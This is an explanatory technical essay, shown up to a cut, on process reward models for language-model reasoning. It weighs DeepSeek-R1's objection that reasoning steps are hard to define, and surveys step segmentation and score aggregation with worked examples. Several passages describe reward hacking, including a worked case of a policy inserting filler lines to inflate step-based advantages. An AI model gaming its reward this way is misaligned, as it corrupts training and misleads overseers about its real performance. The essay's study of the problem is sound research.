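# Whether the difficulty of defining steps undermines process reward models

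## What a process reward model does and where it uses steps

A process reward model (PRM) gives a separate score to each intermediate step of a language model's reasoning. Language models do better on hard problems when they write out their working before they answer, and researchers call that working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead gives the whole trace one score, usually an estimate of whether the final answer is right. Developers use both kinds of score to pick the best of several answers and to train the model that writes them.

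A step here means a stretch of the trace that receives its own score. In school arithmetic, steps are easy to identify because each line of working is one. But in its report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek objected that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. How serious this objection is depends on which parts of the method need a definition of a step, and following one small solution from start to finish helps show this.

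### A solution with one wrong line

Suppose a model gets this problem. A school buys 14 boxes of pencils with 12 in each box. It gives 5 pencils to each of its 30 pupils and shares the rest equally among 3 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? The model writes:

1. The school buys 14 boxes with 12 pencils in each.
2. That makes 14 × 12 = 168 pencils.
3. The pupils take 30 × 5 = 120 pencils.
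4. That leaves 168 − 120 = 48 pencils.
5. Each classroom gets 48 ÷ 3 = 16 pencils.
6. The answer is 16.

The right answer is 6. The error is in line 3, where 30 × 5 should be 150. The arithmetic in lines 4 and 5 is correct but uses the wrong number from line 3.

When an ORM is trained on this trace, a program compares 16 with 6 and marks the whole trace wrong, without indicating where the error is. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a hard case of credit assignment, which means deciding which parts of a trace deserve reward or blame for its result. The ORM has to learn from many such labels that multiplications like the one in line 3 are the problem. A label on each step gives the location of the error directly.

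Outcome labels also mark a solution as correct when bad reasoning happens to produce the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) show a solution about face masks in which the model writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gets the correct total of 12. They found that in the best earlier system, 14% of the solutions with a right answer had at least one wrong step.

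### Cutting the trace

A trace has to be divided into steps before anyone can label or score them. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) includes this division in its formal definition of a PRM as a function that takes a trace and returns a list of pairs, each consisting of a piece of the trace and a reward for that piece. Under this definition, an ORM is a PRM that treats the whole trace as one piece.

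The pencil solution has six steps if each line is a step. If lines 2 and 3 formed a single step instead, that step would count as wrong, and a PRM trained on it would receive a negative label for text that includes the correct calculation 14 × 12 = 168.

Three early papers set the pattern for most later work, and all three relied on the layout of the text to define steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. They divided each trace into steps at line breaks. This convention could cause labeling errors. In one of their printed examples, an annotator marked a blank line as the first error in a solution that Uesato and colleagues would have judged correct.

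Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and first trained their generator to lay out its solutions in steps. They prompted a model for step-by-step solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the generator on them for one pass through the data. They say this was meant to teach the format and no new skill.

The third paper, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), came from a group that included DeepSeek researchers. It gives no rule for dividing a solution into steps; the solutions it prints are already numbered "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on.

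All three papers used models prompted or fine-tuned to write in short numbered or separated lines, and treated each line as a step, so they didn't need a theory of steps. These line breaks are a formatting convention, and none of the papers tests what happens when a model writes in some other way.

### Labelling the steps

With the cuts in place, each step needs a label. The three papers would label the pencil solution in three different ways.

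Uesato and colleagues showed human annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if its content was incorrect or if a solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Every step before the first major mistake is labelled correct, and that step and all later ones are labelled incorrect, so lines 1 and 2 are correct and lines 3 to 6 are incorrect. The resulting dataset was small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

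Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark steps positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first negative one, so lines 4 to 6 would get no label. Line 1 only restates the problem, and its label depends on which of the paper's two definitions of neutral is used. In the main text, a neutral label signals ambiguity, for instance a step that is subtly misleading, so line 1 would be positive. The annotators' instructions, summarised in an appendix, define neutral as correct and reasonable but without progress towards the solution, so line 1 would be neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For a sample of 150 test questions from PRM800K, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports an average of 7.7 steps per solution, with 11.2% of the steps marked as errors.

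Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators with rollouts, which are completions sampled from a chosen point in the trace. A second model, the completer, writes several endings after each line. Under the rule they used for training, a line counts as good if any of its endings reaches the known answer. Line 3 would usually fail this test, but it would pass if a single rollout corrected the slip and reached the answer. On 160 steps that they labelled by hand, the automatic labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts per step. Accuracy fell with more rollouts because lucky recoveries became more common. The method let them label roughly 440,000 solutions without paying an annotator. Human judgment and sampled continuations remain the two main sources of step labels, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs.

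*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that the early papers never formally defined a correct step, and offers two axioms. If every step of a solution is correct, the final answer is right; if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. These axioms rule out the face-mask solution by definition, because under them a trace with a right answer can't contain an incorrect step. But one reason for wanting process supervision was to catch traces that reach the right answer despite an incorrect step.

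Human annotators do not resolve the question either. When the final answer was wrong, as it often was in the training data, Uesato's annotators agreed 92% of the time on which step failed first. When the answer was right and they judged whether the whole trace was sound, raw agreement was 87%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while a flaw in a successful solution can be subtle.

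### Training on the labels and combining the scores

The training itself is ordinary. Let $r_i$ be the score that the PRM gives to step $i$, a number between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Over $K$ labelled steps the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

and training adjusts the PRM to make it small. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list this among the standard objectives for PRMs that output a bare score. An ORM uses the same formula with $K = 1$.

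The first three lines of the pencil solution have labels 1, 1 and 0. A PRM that scores them 0.98, 0.97 and 0.20 incurs a loss of about 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.22 = 0.27. If it had scored the third line 0.90, that line alone would have added 2.30, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Because the loss sums over steps, a solution divided into more steps also weighs more in training unless someone corrects for it.

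Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the lowest score and cited Lightman's paper, although that paper had tried the minimum and settled on the product. Suppose the trained PRM gives the last three lines of the pencil solution 0.30 each. The product over all six lines is then about 0.005, and the minimum is 0.20. A correct six-line solution that scores 0.97 on every line has a product of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.97, so it ranks higher under both rules.

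The product of the step scores is the more sensitive of the two to how a solution is divided into steps. Suppose a solution's text stays the same and every sound step scores 0.97, whatever its length. The solution scores 0.91 if it is divided into three sound steps, but only 0.69 if it is divided into twelve. It would then lose to a six-step solution that scores 0.73 with five sound steps and one doubtful step scored at 0.85.

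If each score were the exact probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, the product of the scores would follow the chain rule of probability, and dividing a solution into more steps would not change it. Real scores carry some leftover doubt at every step, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product they use is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Using the minimum score avoids the multiplication, but the result depends on a single score, and a long step could hide a small error among several correct lines.

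Scoring solutions by the product or the minimum of their step scores made little difference. With neutral steps counted as positive, the product gave a solve rate of 78.2% on 500 test problems and the minimum gave 77.6%, a gap of three problems. But all of those solutions came from one generator and had one format, which is about the easiest setting for either rule.

### Using the scores

At inference time, when a model is answering questions and no longer learning, the simplest use is best-of-N selection: sample N solutions, score them all and keep the top one. Here the early evidence for PRMs is good. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, Lightman's PRM picked a correct solution from 100 samples 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, which muddies the comparison, so the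 authors also trained small models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of label. Step labels still won at every amount of data. (The labels in that experiment came from their large PRM, not from people.)

A PRM can also guide an answer while the model is writing it. The PRM scores several candidate next steps, and the model continues from the best one. Uesato and colleagues tried this and found it slightly worse than ranking finished solutions. They found that all the candidates for a step often contained the same mistake, so the PRM had no better step to select. Zheng and colleagues describe later systems that combine PRMs with more elaborate searches.

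The other use is reinforcement learning, in which a model (the policy) produces answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode. They sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, repeated this until the solution was complete, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. This produced 12.9% wrong answers, no better than the 12.7% from the equivalent procedure with an ORM. Their ORM agreed with the human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on (85% against 77%), so it was already partly functioning as a PRM. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

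Wang and colleagues did find a gain from giving a reward at the end of every step. These rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using rewards from an ORM. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. On these three papers alone, the evidence for using PRMs to judge finished answers is stronger than the evidence for using them in training.

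Much of the later argument concerns one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers (64 in that paper) and scores each one. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The older method, PPO, trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory. Suppose the group for the pencil problem has four answers, and the one right answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With outcome rewards, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, every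 step of an answer gets the same advantage, so the correct multiplication in line 2 gets −0.58, just like the slip in line 3.

DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, also describes a process version of it. A PRM places a reward on the last token of each step (a token is a word or fragment of a word), and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that point to the end of the answer. Tokens in line 2 and line 3 can therefore have different advantages. The method needs the exact position where each step ends, and because the rewards are summed, splitting line 4 into two steps would add a term to the sum for every token before that line.

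The pipeline depends on a definition of a step in four places:

- cutting, where a rule or a model decides which stretches of the trace will get scores;
- labelling, where a person or a set of rollouts has to judge a stretch that is neither too small to mean anything nor so large that it mixes good work with bad;
- combining, where the number and size of the steps affect the score of the whole solution;
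- assigning reward, where the end of each step fixes which tokens the training reinforces.

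## The argument in the DeepSeek-R1 report

DeepSeek's objection to step definitions is a single sentence in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The objection matters because of the results the company got without a PRM. It trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without fine-tuning it on worked solutions beforehand. The training used the GRPO algorithm and simple rules for rewards. A program checked the final answer or ran the model's code against test cases, and another rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between two markers. On AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek-R1, which added a small set of worked examples and further rounds of training, reached 79.8%, about level with OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%.

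Two core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had already worked with PRMs and published gains from step rewards. Peiyi Wang is the first author of Math-Shepherd, and Zhihong Shao is the first author of the paper that introduced GRPO.

### Three limitations

Guo and colleagues discuss PRMs under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts", which appears in the main text of the report's first version and in an appendix of a later one. The wording about PRMs is the same in both. They call PRMs a reasonable method and list three limitations that "may hinder its ultimate success".

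The DeepSeek-R1 report gives three limitations of process reward models (PRMs). The one at issue here is that "it is challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". The second is that "determining whether the current intermediate step is correct is a challenging task". According to the report, labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and labels from people do not scale. The third is that "once a model-based PRM is introduced, it inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. For example, a policy might learn to write steps that the PRM scores highly whether or not they help to solve the problem. The report adds that retraining the PRM takes more computing and complicates the whole procedure.

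The DeepSeek-R1 report also concedes that PRMs are good at picking the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search, but it concludes that in large-scale reinforcement learning these advantages were limited compared with the extra computation. Its section on the failures opens with a disclaimer that they do not show the approaches are "incapable of developing effective reasoning models".

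This is a judgment about whether the benefits of PRMs outweigh their drawbacks in one use. The sentence about steps is also narrow, because the words "explicitly", "fine-grain" and "general" each limit it. It doesn't cover a rule that cuts traces into a few large blocks, a rule that works only for school arithmetic, or a model that cuts traces sensibly even though nobody can write down how.

### What the paper leaves out

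The conclusion refers to "our experiments", but Guo and colleagues describe none of them. They don't explain how they divided traces into steps or labelled the steps, and they give no score for a policy trained with a PRM. A reader therefore can't tell whether badly placed step boundaries contributed to the problems they report.

It is also unclear which policy the PRM trials used. The DeepSeek-R1 report dates the failures to the early stages of the project. Elsewhere, its appendix reports that the project initially ran reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and that neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Substantial gains came only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. If the PRM trials used the small models, reinforcement learning was failing on those models anyway.

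The DeepSeek-R1 report says that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no neural reward model, whether for outcomes or for process, because of the risk of reward hacking and the resources that retraining takes. Both reasons apply as much to ORMs as to PRMs, and the explanation doesn't mention steps. It also says only that a neural reward model "may suffer" from reward hacking, whereas the report's section on failures says that a PRM "inevitably" leads to it.

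The next paragraph of that section describes another failed attempt, which bears more directly on steps. The team tried Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores many partial solutions and returns to the promising ones. The search needs points at which to branch, so they prompted the model to mark its own reasoning steps with tags. They report that the number of possible continuations was huge and that it was difficult to train a model to evaluate partial solutions. DeepSeek therefore had a way to get a model to mark steps, and the problems it reported were with searching and scoring, not with where the tags fell. This is weak evidence, since the team doesn't say how good the tags were.

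### The premises

With its gaps filled in, the case against PRMs in large-scale reinforcement learning runs as follows.

1. A PRM rewards steps, so a rule, a person or a model has to cut each trace into steps.
2. In general reasoning, nobody can explicitly define a fine-grained step.
3. A PRM is worth training against only if the cuts fall where a correct definition would put them.
4. Judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale.
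5. A policy trained against a PRM will learn to exploit it, and retraining the PRM is expensive.
6. Therefore, in large-scale reinforcement learning, a PRM brings too little benefit for its cost.

Guo and colleagues never state premise 3, but without it, the difficulty of defining a step does not support their conclusion. Even if nobody can define a step, a developer can still split solutions at line breaks, train the PRM and see whether the policy improves. This only requires usable boundaries. Teachers similarly give partial credit for lines of working in exams without a definition of a step.

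The premise has some merit, because badly placed step boundaries do spoil labels, as merging lines 2 and 3 of the pencil solution would. But this is a matter of degree, and PRMs can tolerate a good deal of error. DeepSeekMath, the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%, citing a comment on the dataset's public issue tracker. Lightman's PRM was trained on that dataset and still chose correct answers more often than the ORM did. Those errors were in the labels, with the boundaries already fixed, so they are only indirect evidence of the harm that bad boundaries would do.

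DeepSeek concedes that PRMs rerank answers well, which makes the premise harder to defend. A PRM reranks answers by scoring their steps, so the answers must first have been divided into steps. If a useful score required correct boundaries, reranking should have failed too. The premise therefore has to be the narrower claim that step boundaries good enough for judging a finished answer may not be good enough for reinforcement learning.

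That narrower claim is plausible because in training, unlike in reranking, the policy changes in response to the scores, and it can change where its steps fall. In the process version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so every extra step adds a term. Suppose the average step reward in the group is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A harmless line that restates the question and scores 0.95 then has a normalised reward of (0.95 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 1.0. If the policy inserts that line just before its final answer, every earlier token gains 1.0 in advantage, although the solution is no better. Where a line break is enough to create a step, training can favour longer answers until such lines become common enough to raise the average.

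On this version of the argument, a loose definition of a step matters because a policy can exploit it, which makes the difficulty of defining steps one source of reward hacking. A better definition is one possible remedy. A developer could also keep using line breaks to mark steps, but combine the rewards so that adding lines doesn't raise the overall reward.

The premises about labelling and reward hacking would support DeepSeek's conclusion even without the claim that steps are hard to define. Labelling partly depends on the definition of a step, since annotators have to know which stretch of text they are judging. Reward hacking affects any learned reward, including one that scores only whole answers.

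The argument also depends on an alternative that works better for general reasoning, and DeepSeek's own reward may not be one. Guo and colleagues write that rules resist reward hacking well, as does a language model that compares the answer with a known correct one. But they say the second method generalises poorly to complex tasks such as open-ended generation and long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. In those tasks a right answer may be as hard to define as a step. The comparison therefore favours outcome rewards mainly in mathematics, code and other fields with checkable answers, and mathematics is also where the early PRM researchers had found usable steps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attempts to replicate the model and found that most of the fine-tuning datasets concentrated on mathematics and code, with limited coverage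 of science, logic puzzles and open-ended questions.

### DeepSeek's earlier result

A year before the DeepSeek-R1 report, DeepSeek researchers compared outcome rewards with process rewards in the paper that introduced GRPO. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with each kind and tested it on GSM8K and MATH. Process rewards did better, which they took as evidence for "fine-grained, step-aware" training signals. They plotted the results as curves and gave no figures for the gap in the text. For future work, they proposed finding efficient ways to build high-quality PRMs, among other directions.

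This doesn't contradict the later verdict, because the PRM was compared with a different alternative. In the earlier experiment, the outcome rewards also came from a trained reward model, so both sides of the comparison were open to reward hacking. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the alternative was a program that checked the answer directly. A PRM can beat a learned ORM and still not be worth the overhead when an exact check is available.

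The traces were also longer. The earlier paper's main training run, on a 7-billion-parameter model, limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A way of dividing short solutions into steps may work much less well on traces this long. If so, the objection about defining steps could explain part of the change of mind, but a stronger competing method and a more resource-intensive pipeline would explain it too, and neither paper separates these causes.

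The DeepSeek-R1 report also treats retraining the reward model only as a drawback, whereas the earlier paper had reported a benefit from it. That paper describes an iterative version of GRPO, in which the researchers kept updating the reward model on new answers from the policy. They ran two rounds and reported a significant improvement, especially in the first.

### Four meanings of "hard to define"

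Stated loosely, the objection is that a step "cannot be defined". That could mean at least four things, and each supports a different conclusion.

| The difficulty | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| There is no fact of the matter about where one step ends and the next begins. | Every way of cutting is a convention, and a PRM does not score natural units of reasoning. | Whether some conventions are useful for training |
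| No written rule carries across domains. | A general PRM needs a separate rule for each domain, or a model that does the cutting. | Whether PRMs work within one domain |
| Annotators do not agree on the boundaries. | Human-made boundaries are noisy, and there is no agreed standard for testing a method of cutting. | Whether a PRM can learn from noisy data |
| No cheap procedure finds the boundaries. | Step rewards may cost too much at scale. | Whether the cost will fall |

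Guo and colleagues write of defining a step "explicitly" and in "general reasoning", which fits the reading that no single rule works across domains. Their conclusion, however, is about computational overhead, and the lack of a general rule supports it only if dividing a trace into steps well takes a lot of compute. They give no evidence that it does. Splitting at line breaks takes almost no compute, so the question is how much better a more demanding method would have to be to justify the extra computation.

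If the lack of a fact of the matter about what counts as a step were enough to undermine PRMs, it would undermine them on the pencil problem too, where one could argue over whether restating the question in line 1 is a step. But PRMs have been useful on problems of that kind, so a conventional boundary can be good enough.

The three early papers give no direct evidence on whether annotators disagree about where steps begin and end, because none of them asked annotators to place the boundaries. In Uesato's study, line breaks had already fixed the steps, and annotators who disagreed about solutions with right answers were judging whether the reasoning was sound. Their disagreements therefore support the objection that correctness is hard to judge.

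The lack of a general rule is the most serious of the four, and it is a problem even in mathematics. Guo and colleagues print part of a trace in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero solves an equation with nested square roots. The model correctly squares both sides, rearranges and reaches a fourth-degree equation. It then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and a remark about "an aha moment", returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

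Uesato's and Lightman's rules are hard to apply to this passage. The interruption contains no mathematics, but it changes what the model does next, so it could be a separate step or the start of the next one. The model abandons the work before the interruption, although that work is correct. The second squaring is also correct, but it repeats an earlier result, so an annotator following Lightman's appendix would probably mark it neutral, which wouldn't reflect its role as a check. The passage is hard to divide because its text serves several purposes at once, and line breaks don't show which of them matters.

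The only format DeepSeek imposed on DeepSeek-R1-Zero was to put the reasoning before the answer. Guo and colleagues explain that they avoided prescribing any particular way of reasoning so that they could observe how the model developed by itself. Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, trained their generator to write its solutions in steps before anyone labelled them. Some of the difficulty of finding steps therefore comes from how a developer trains the policy. Asking for marked steps might make a model reason worse, but the DeepSeek-R1 report doesn't test this.

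A later system shows that developers may decline to score parts of a trace even when the boundaries are explicit. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models to reason in rounds. At the end of a round the model writes a summary, and in the next round it sees only the question and that summary. The model decides when to end a round, and special markers set off the summary, so a program can find the boundary without a definition of a step. The researchers criticise an earlier system that used chunks of fixed size for "imposing rigid boundaries that ignore the natural structure of reasoning", so they evidently think some ways of dividing a trace are better than others.

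Yet they give every round of a trace the same reward, which depends on whether the final answer is right and how many rounds the model took. A wrong answer earns nothing. They reason that a good first summary deserves credit if it makes a correct solution possible in a later round. This credit assignment problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the boundaries, because a separate reward for the first summary would require estimating how much it helped.

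Yan and colleagues report that their method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 by 21%, a gain of 9% over conventional reinforcement learning on long traces. The model, which DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, learned from one shared reward for each trace. They compared the method with ordinary long-form reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether scoring each round separately would have worked better.

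## Cutting a reasoning trace into steps

Most PRMs still split traces by a fixed rule, usually starting a new step at every double line break. *TRACES* (2026), which reviews ways of cutting a trace, describes this as apparently the most common definition of a reasoning step but finds no consensus on one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the double line break for all but one of the PRMs it trained for comparison with its own. The exception calculates rewards from the probability of the text, which an inserted delimiter would have changed. Other developers cut at sentence ends, at labels such as "Step 1", at words such as "wait", or after a fixed number of tokens.

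### Where fixed rules fail

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows part of a solution in which a small model simplifies an expression with complex numbers. The model leaves a blank line before and after each equation, so the double-line-break rule treats the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" as one step and the equation they introduce as another. A verifier can't judge the words on their own because they make no claim. The rule splits the simplification into at least five steps, while the segmentation that Xiong and colleagues prefer keeps it as one.

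Their example also shows an advantage of short steps that they don't discuss. With $z = x + yi$, the expression $z - i + 2$ equals $(x+2) + (y-1)i$, but the model writes $(x+2) + yi$. Splitting at double line breaks puts this mistake in its own step. Their preferred segmentation puts it in the same chunk as a correct expansion of $z^2 + 4i - 3$, so a negative label would cover both. Longer chunks give the verifier a complete thought to judge, but their labels locate errors less precisely.

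*Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that double line breaks can also fall inside a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases. It proposes splitting only at breaks that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which would keep "we have:" together with its equation. This rule doesn't help with the opposite problem, noted in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), where distinct steps are merged because one line contains several sentences.

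Cutting at sentence ends as well as line breaks separates those sentences but brings back the empty steps. In *PDCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) chose this rule for questions about images because it is simple and matches an earlier method. One of the steps they print is "Substituting these into the formula for the average value, we get:". Cutting by token count does not depend on layout, but a cut can fall in the middle of a thought. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reduces this problem by extending each step to the next line break.

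Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, split the long traces of reasoning models using words that signal a change of direction, such as "however", "thus", "so", "but" and "wait". Their program cuts at the start of a sentence that contains one of these words, keeps a minimum distance between cuts, and skips the opening of the trace, where the model usually restates the problem. They chose a rule because, they argue, a second model would add its own uncertainty. The rule suits traces that change direction often, but it wouldn't cut the pencil solution at all, because none of its six lines contains any of those five words.

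According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), the format of a trace depends heavily on the model's training examples. One splitting rule can therefore produce steps of very different sizes. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction of earlier work, encountered this problem with four models. The researchers told the models to put each step on its own line, but the program split traces at blank lines. It could therefore treat a trace that followed the instructions exactly as a single step. Because of this rule, the researchers excluded between 0% and 14% of traces, depending on the model.

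Step counts also vary between subjects in ways that don't follow difficulty. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one rule-based procedure to split the traces of a single small model into steps. The traces averaged 4.6 steps on olympiad mathematics problems and 9.9 on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends splitting traces at double line breaks because this matches how language models lay out their reasoning. It cites the human labels in PRM800K as a sign that paragraph boundaries often match people's sense of a subgoal, but concedes that direct validation of ways to split traces "remains limited". The PRM800K evidence is weak because Lightman and colleagues had trained their generator to use a format that already set the boundaries.

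### How the number of steps distorts a score

Xiong and colleagues report that most open thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, produce more than 150 steps per trace under the double-line-break rule, with only about 30 tokens in each. Multiplying step scores already penalises short solutions that have more steps, and on traces this long the penalty becomes severe. Suppose a PRM gives every sound step 0.98. A trace with 6 steps then scores

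$$0.98^{6} \approx 0.89$$

and a trace with 150 steps scores

$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$$

although the reasoning is equally sound. For the longer trace to reach 0.89, the PRM would have to give each step about 0.9992.

Developers compare answers to the same question, so the lengths will usually differ by less than this. Even so, a sound trace of 100 steps would score 0.13, more than twice the score of a sound trace of 150 steps. Multiplication is also still in use. Fadeeva and colleagues, for example, define the verifier's score for a trace as the product of its step scores.

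Taking the lowest step score instead makes a sound trace more likely to be scored low by mistake the more steps it has. Suppose a PRM mistakenly gives a very low score to 1% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound trace of 6 steps then has about a 6% chance of receiving at least one such score, and one of 150 steps has about a 78% chance.

Many of the extra steps contribute little. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) labelled the steps in traces that Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME 2024, and classed 73.0% of them as irrelevant or repetitive. Each of those steps would still add a factor to the product of the step scores and another chance of a false alarm to their minimum.

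### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, use the policy's own uncertainty to place the boundaries. A language model chooses each token from a probability distribution. If the token it samples had a low probability, the model had no clear favourite at that point, and Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign of a decision worth scoring. Their method has four stages:

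1. The policy writes 30 solutions to each training problem, and a program records the probability of every sampled token.
2. The researchers set a threshold so that about 2% of all tokens fall below it.
3. A step ends at each token below the threshold, and the last step ends with the solution.
4. The policy writes 8 rollouts from the end of each step. These supply the labels for training the PRM, under the same rule that Wang and colleagues used.

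This gives one boundary for every 50 tokens on average. Liu and colleagues base the 2% on the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking, for which they cite Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. That is no reason to expect the same figure to suit a language model. *PRPO* (2026) uses a related signal, cutting where the distribution over possible next tokens is most spread out.

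The boundaries often fall inside calculations. In mathematical solutions from a model based on Mistral, tokens in formulas made up 3.85% of the text but 21.03% of the boundaries. In the pencil solution, a boundary might come directly after "120" in line 3, where the model gets the product wrong. But a mistake the model makes confidently creates no boundary of its own and ends up in the same step as whatever follows it.

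For code, Liu and colleagues report that 80% of the boundaries fall in comments, which they say hold only 19% of the tokens. They take this as a sign that the model is less certain when it plans than when it writes code. However, their table lists comments as 74% of the tokens and 20% of the lines. If the table is right, the share of boundaries in comments is only slightly higher than the share of tokens.

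They tested their PRMs by using them to guide a model as it wrote. Whenever the probability of the model's most likely next token fell below the threshold, the PRM scored several likely candidates and the model continued with the highest-scoring one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with two earlier PRMs for comparison. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and the last two rows show results on programming tests.

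| Test | No guidance | PRM with confidence-based steps | Math-Shepherd PRM | ER-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.1 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| LeetCode | 26.3 | 28.0 | not tested | not tested |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.2 | 19.9 | not tested | not tested |

The gains in programming are small. The LeetCode test has 175 problems, so the improvement there amounts to three more problems solved.

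The comparison with the other two PRMs doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries, because those PRMs had different training data. Both were trained on problems from the MATH test set, though not those in MATH500, and Math-Shepherd's solutions and rollouts came from several models, whereas Liu and colleagues used one. These differences probably helped the other two PRMs. But the test favoured Liu's PRM, which was trained to score at low-confidence tokens, while the older PRMs were trained to score at line breaks.

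Liu and colleagues also report that producing their training data took less than 70% as much computation as either rival's. Part of the saving over ER-PRM comes from using 8 rollouts per step instead of 16, rather than from the step boundaries. In programming, the boundaries themselves save work because solutions averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.69 steps. At 8 rollouts per step, each solution needs about 46 rollouts instead of the 115 it would need if every line were a step.

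A clean test would train two PRMs on the same solutions and change only the step boundaries, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. In their closest experiment, they kept each trained PRM fixed, changed the positions at which it scored finished solutions, and used the scores to pick the best of 64. Their Llama-based PRM reached 90.45% with confidence-based positions and 90.22% with five random ones. Their Mistral-based PRM reached 85.82% with confidence-based positions and 86.96% with random ones. The Math-Shepherd PRM dropped from 86.50% at line breaks to 86.20% at random positions, and ER-PRM lost about one point with the same change.

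Liu and colleagues conclude that their PRMs generalise well to new scoring positions. The result also suggests that where a trained PRM gives its scores hardly matters, which counts against the unstated premise in DeepSeek's argument, at least for reranking. The result doesn't show whether the boundaries matter during training.

The boundaries also depend on the policy. In the Mistral-based model's solutions, line breaks made up 3.85% of tokens and 2.70% of boundaries, so they were less likely than an average token to end a step. In a Llama-based model's solutions, they made up 2.47% of tokens and 6.69% of boundaries, nearly three times their share of tokens. If training makes a policy more confident, a fixed threshold will produce fewer steps, and the developer will have to keep adjusting the threshold.

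### Training the model to mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues instead wrote down what they wanted a step to be and taught the policy to mark it. They call the resulting steps chunks, and their instructions contain three principles:

- a chunk serves a single, clear purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one self-contained calculation;
- its lines form one uninterrupted line of reasoning;
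- a new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, for instance when the model moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

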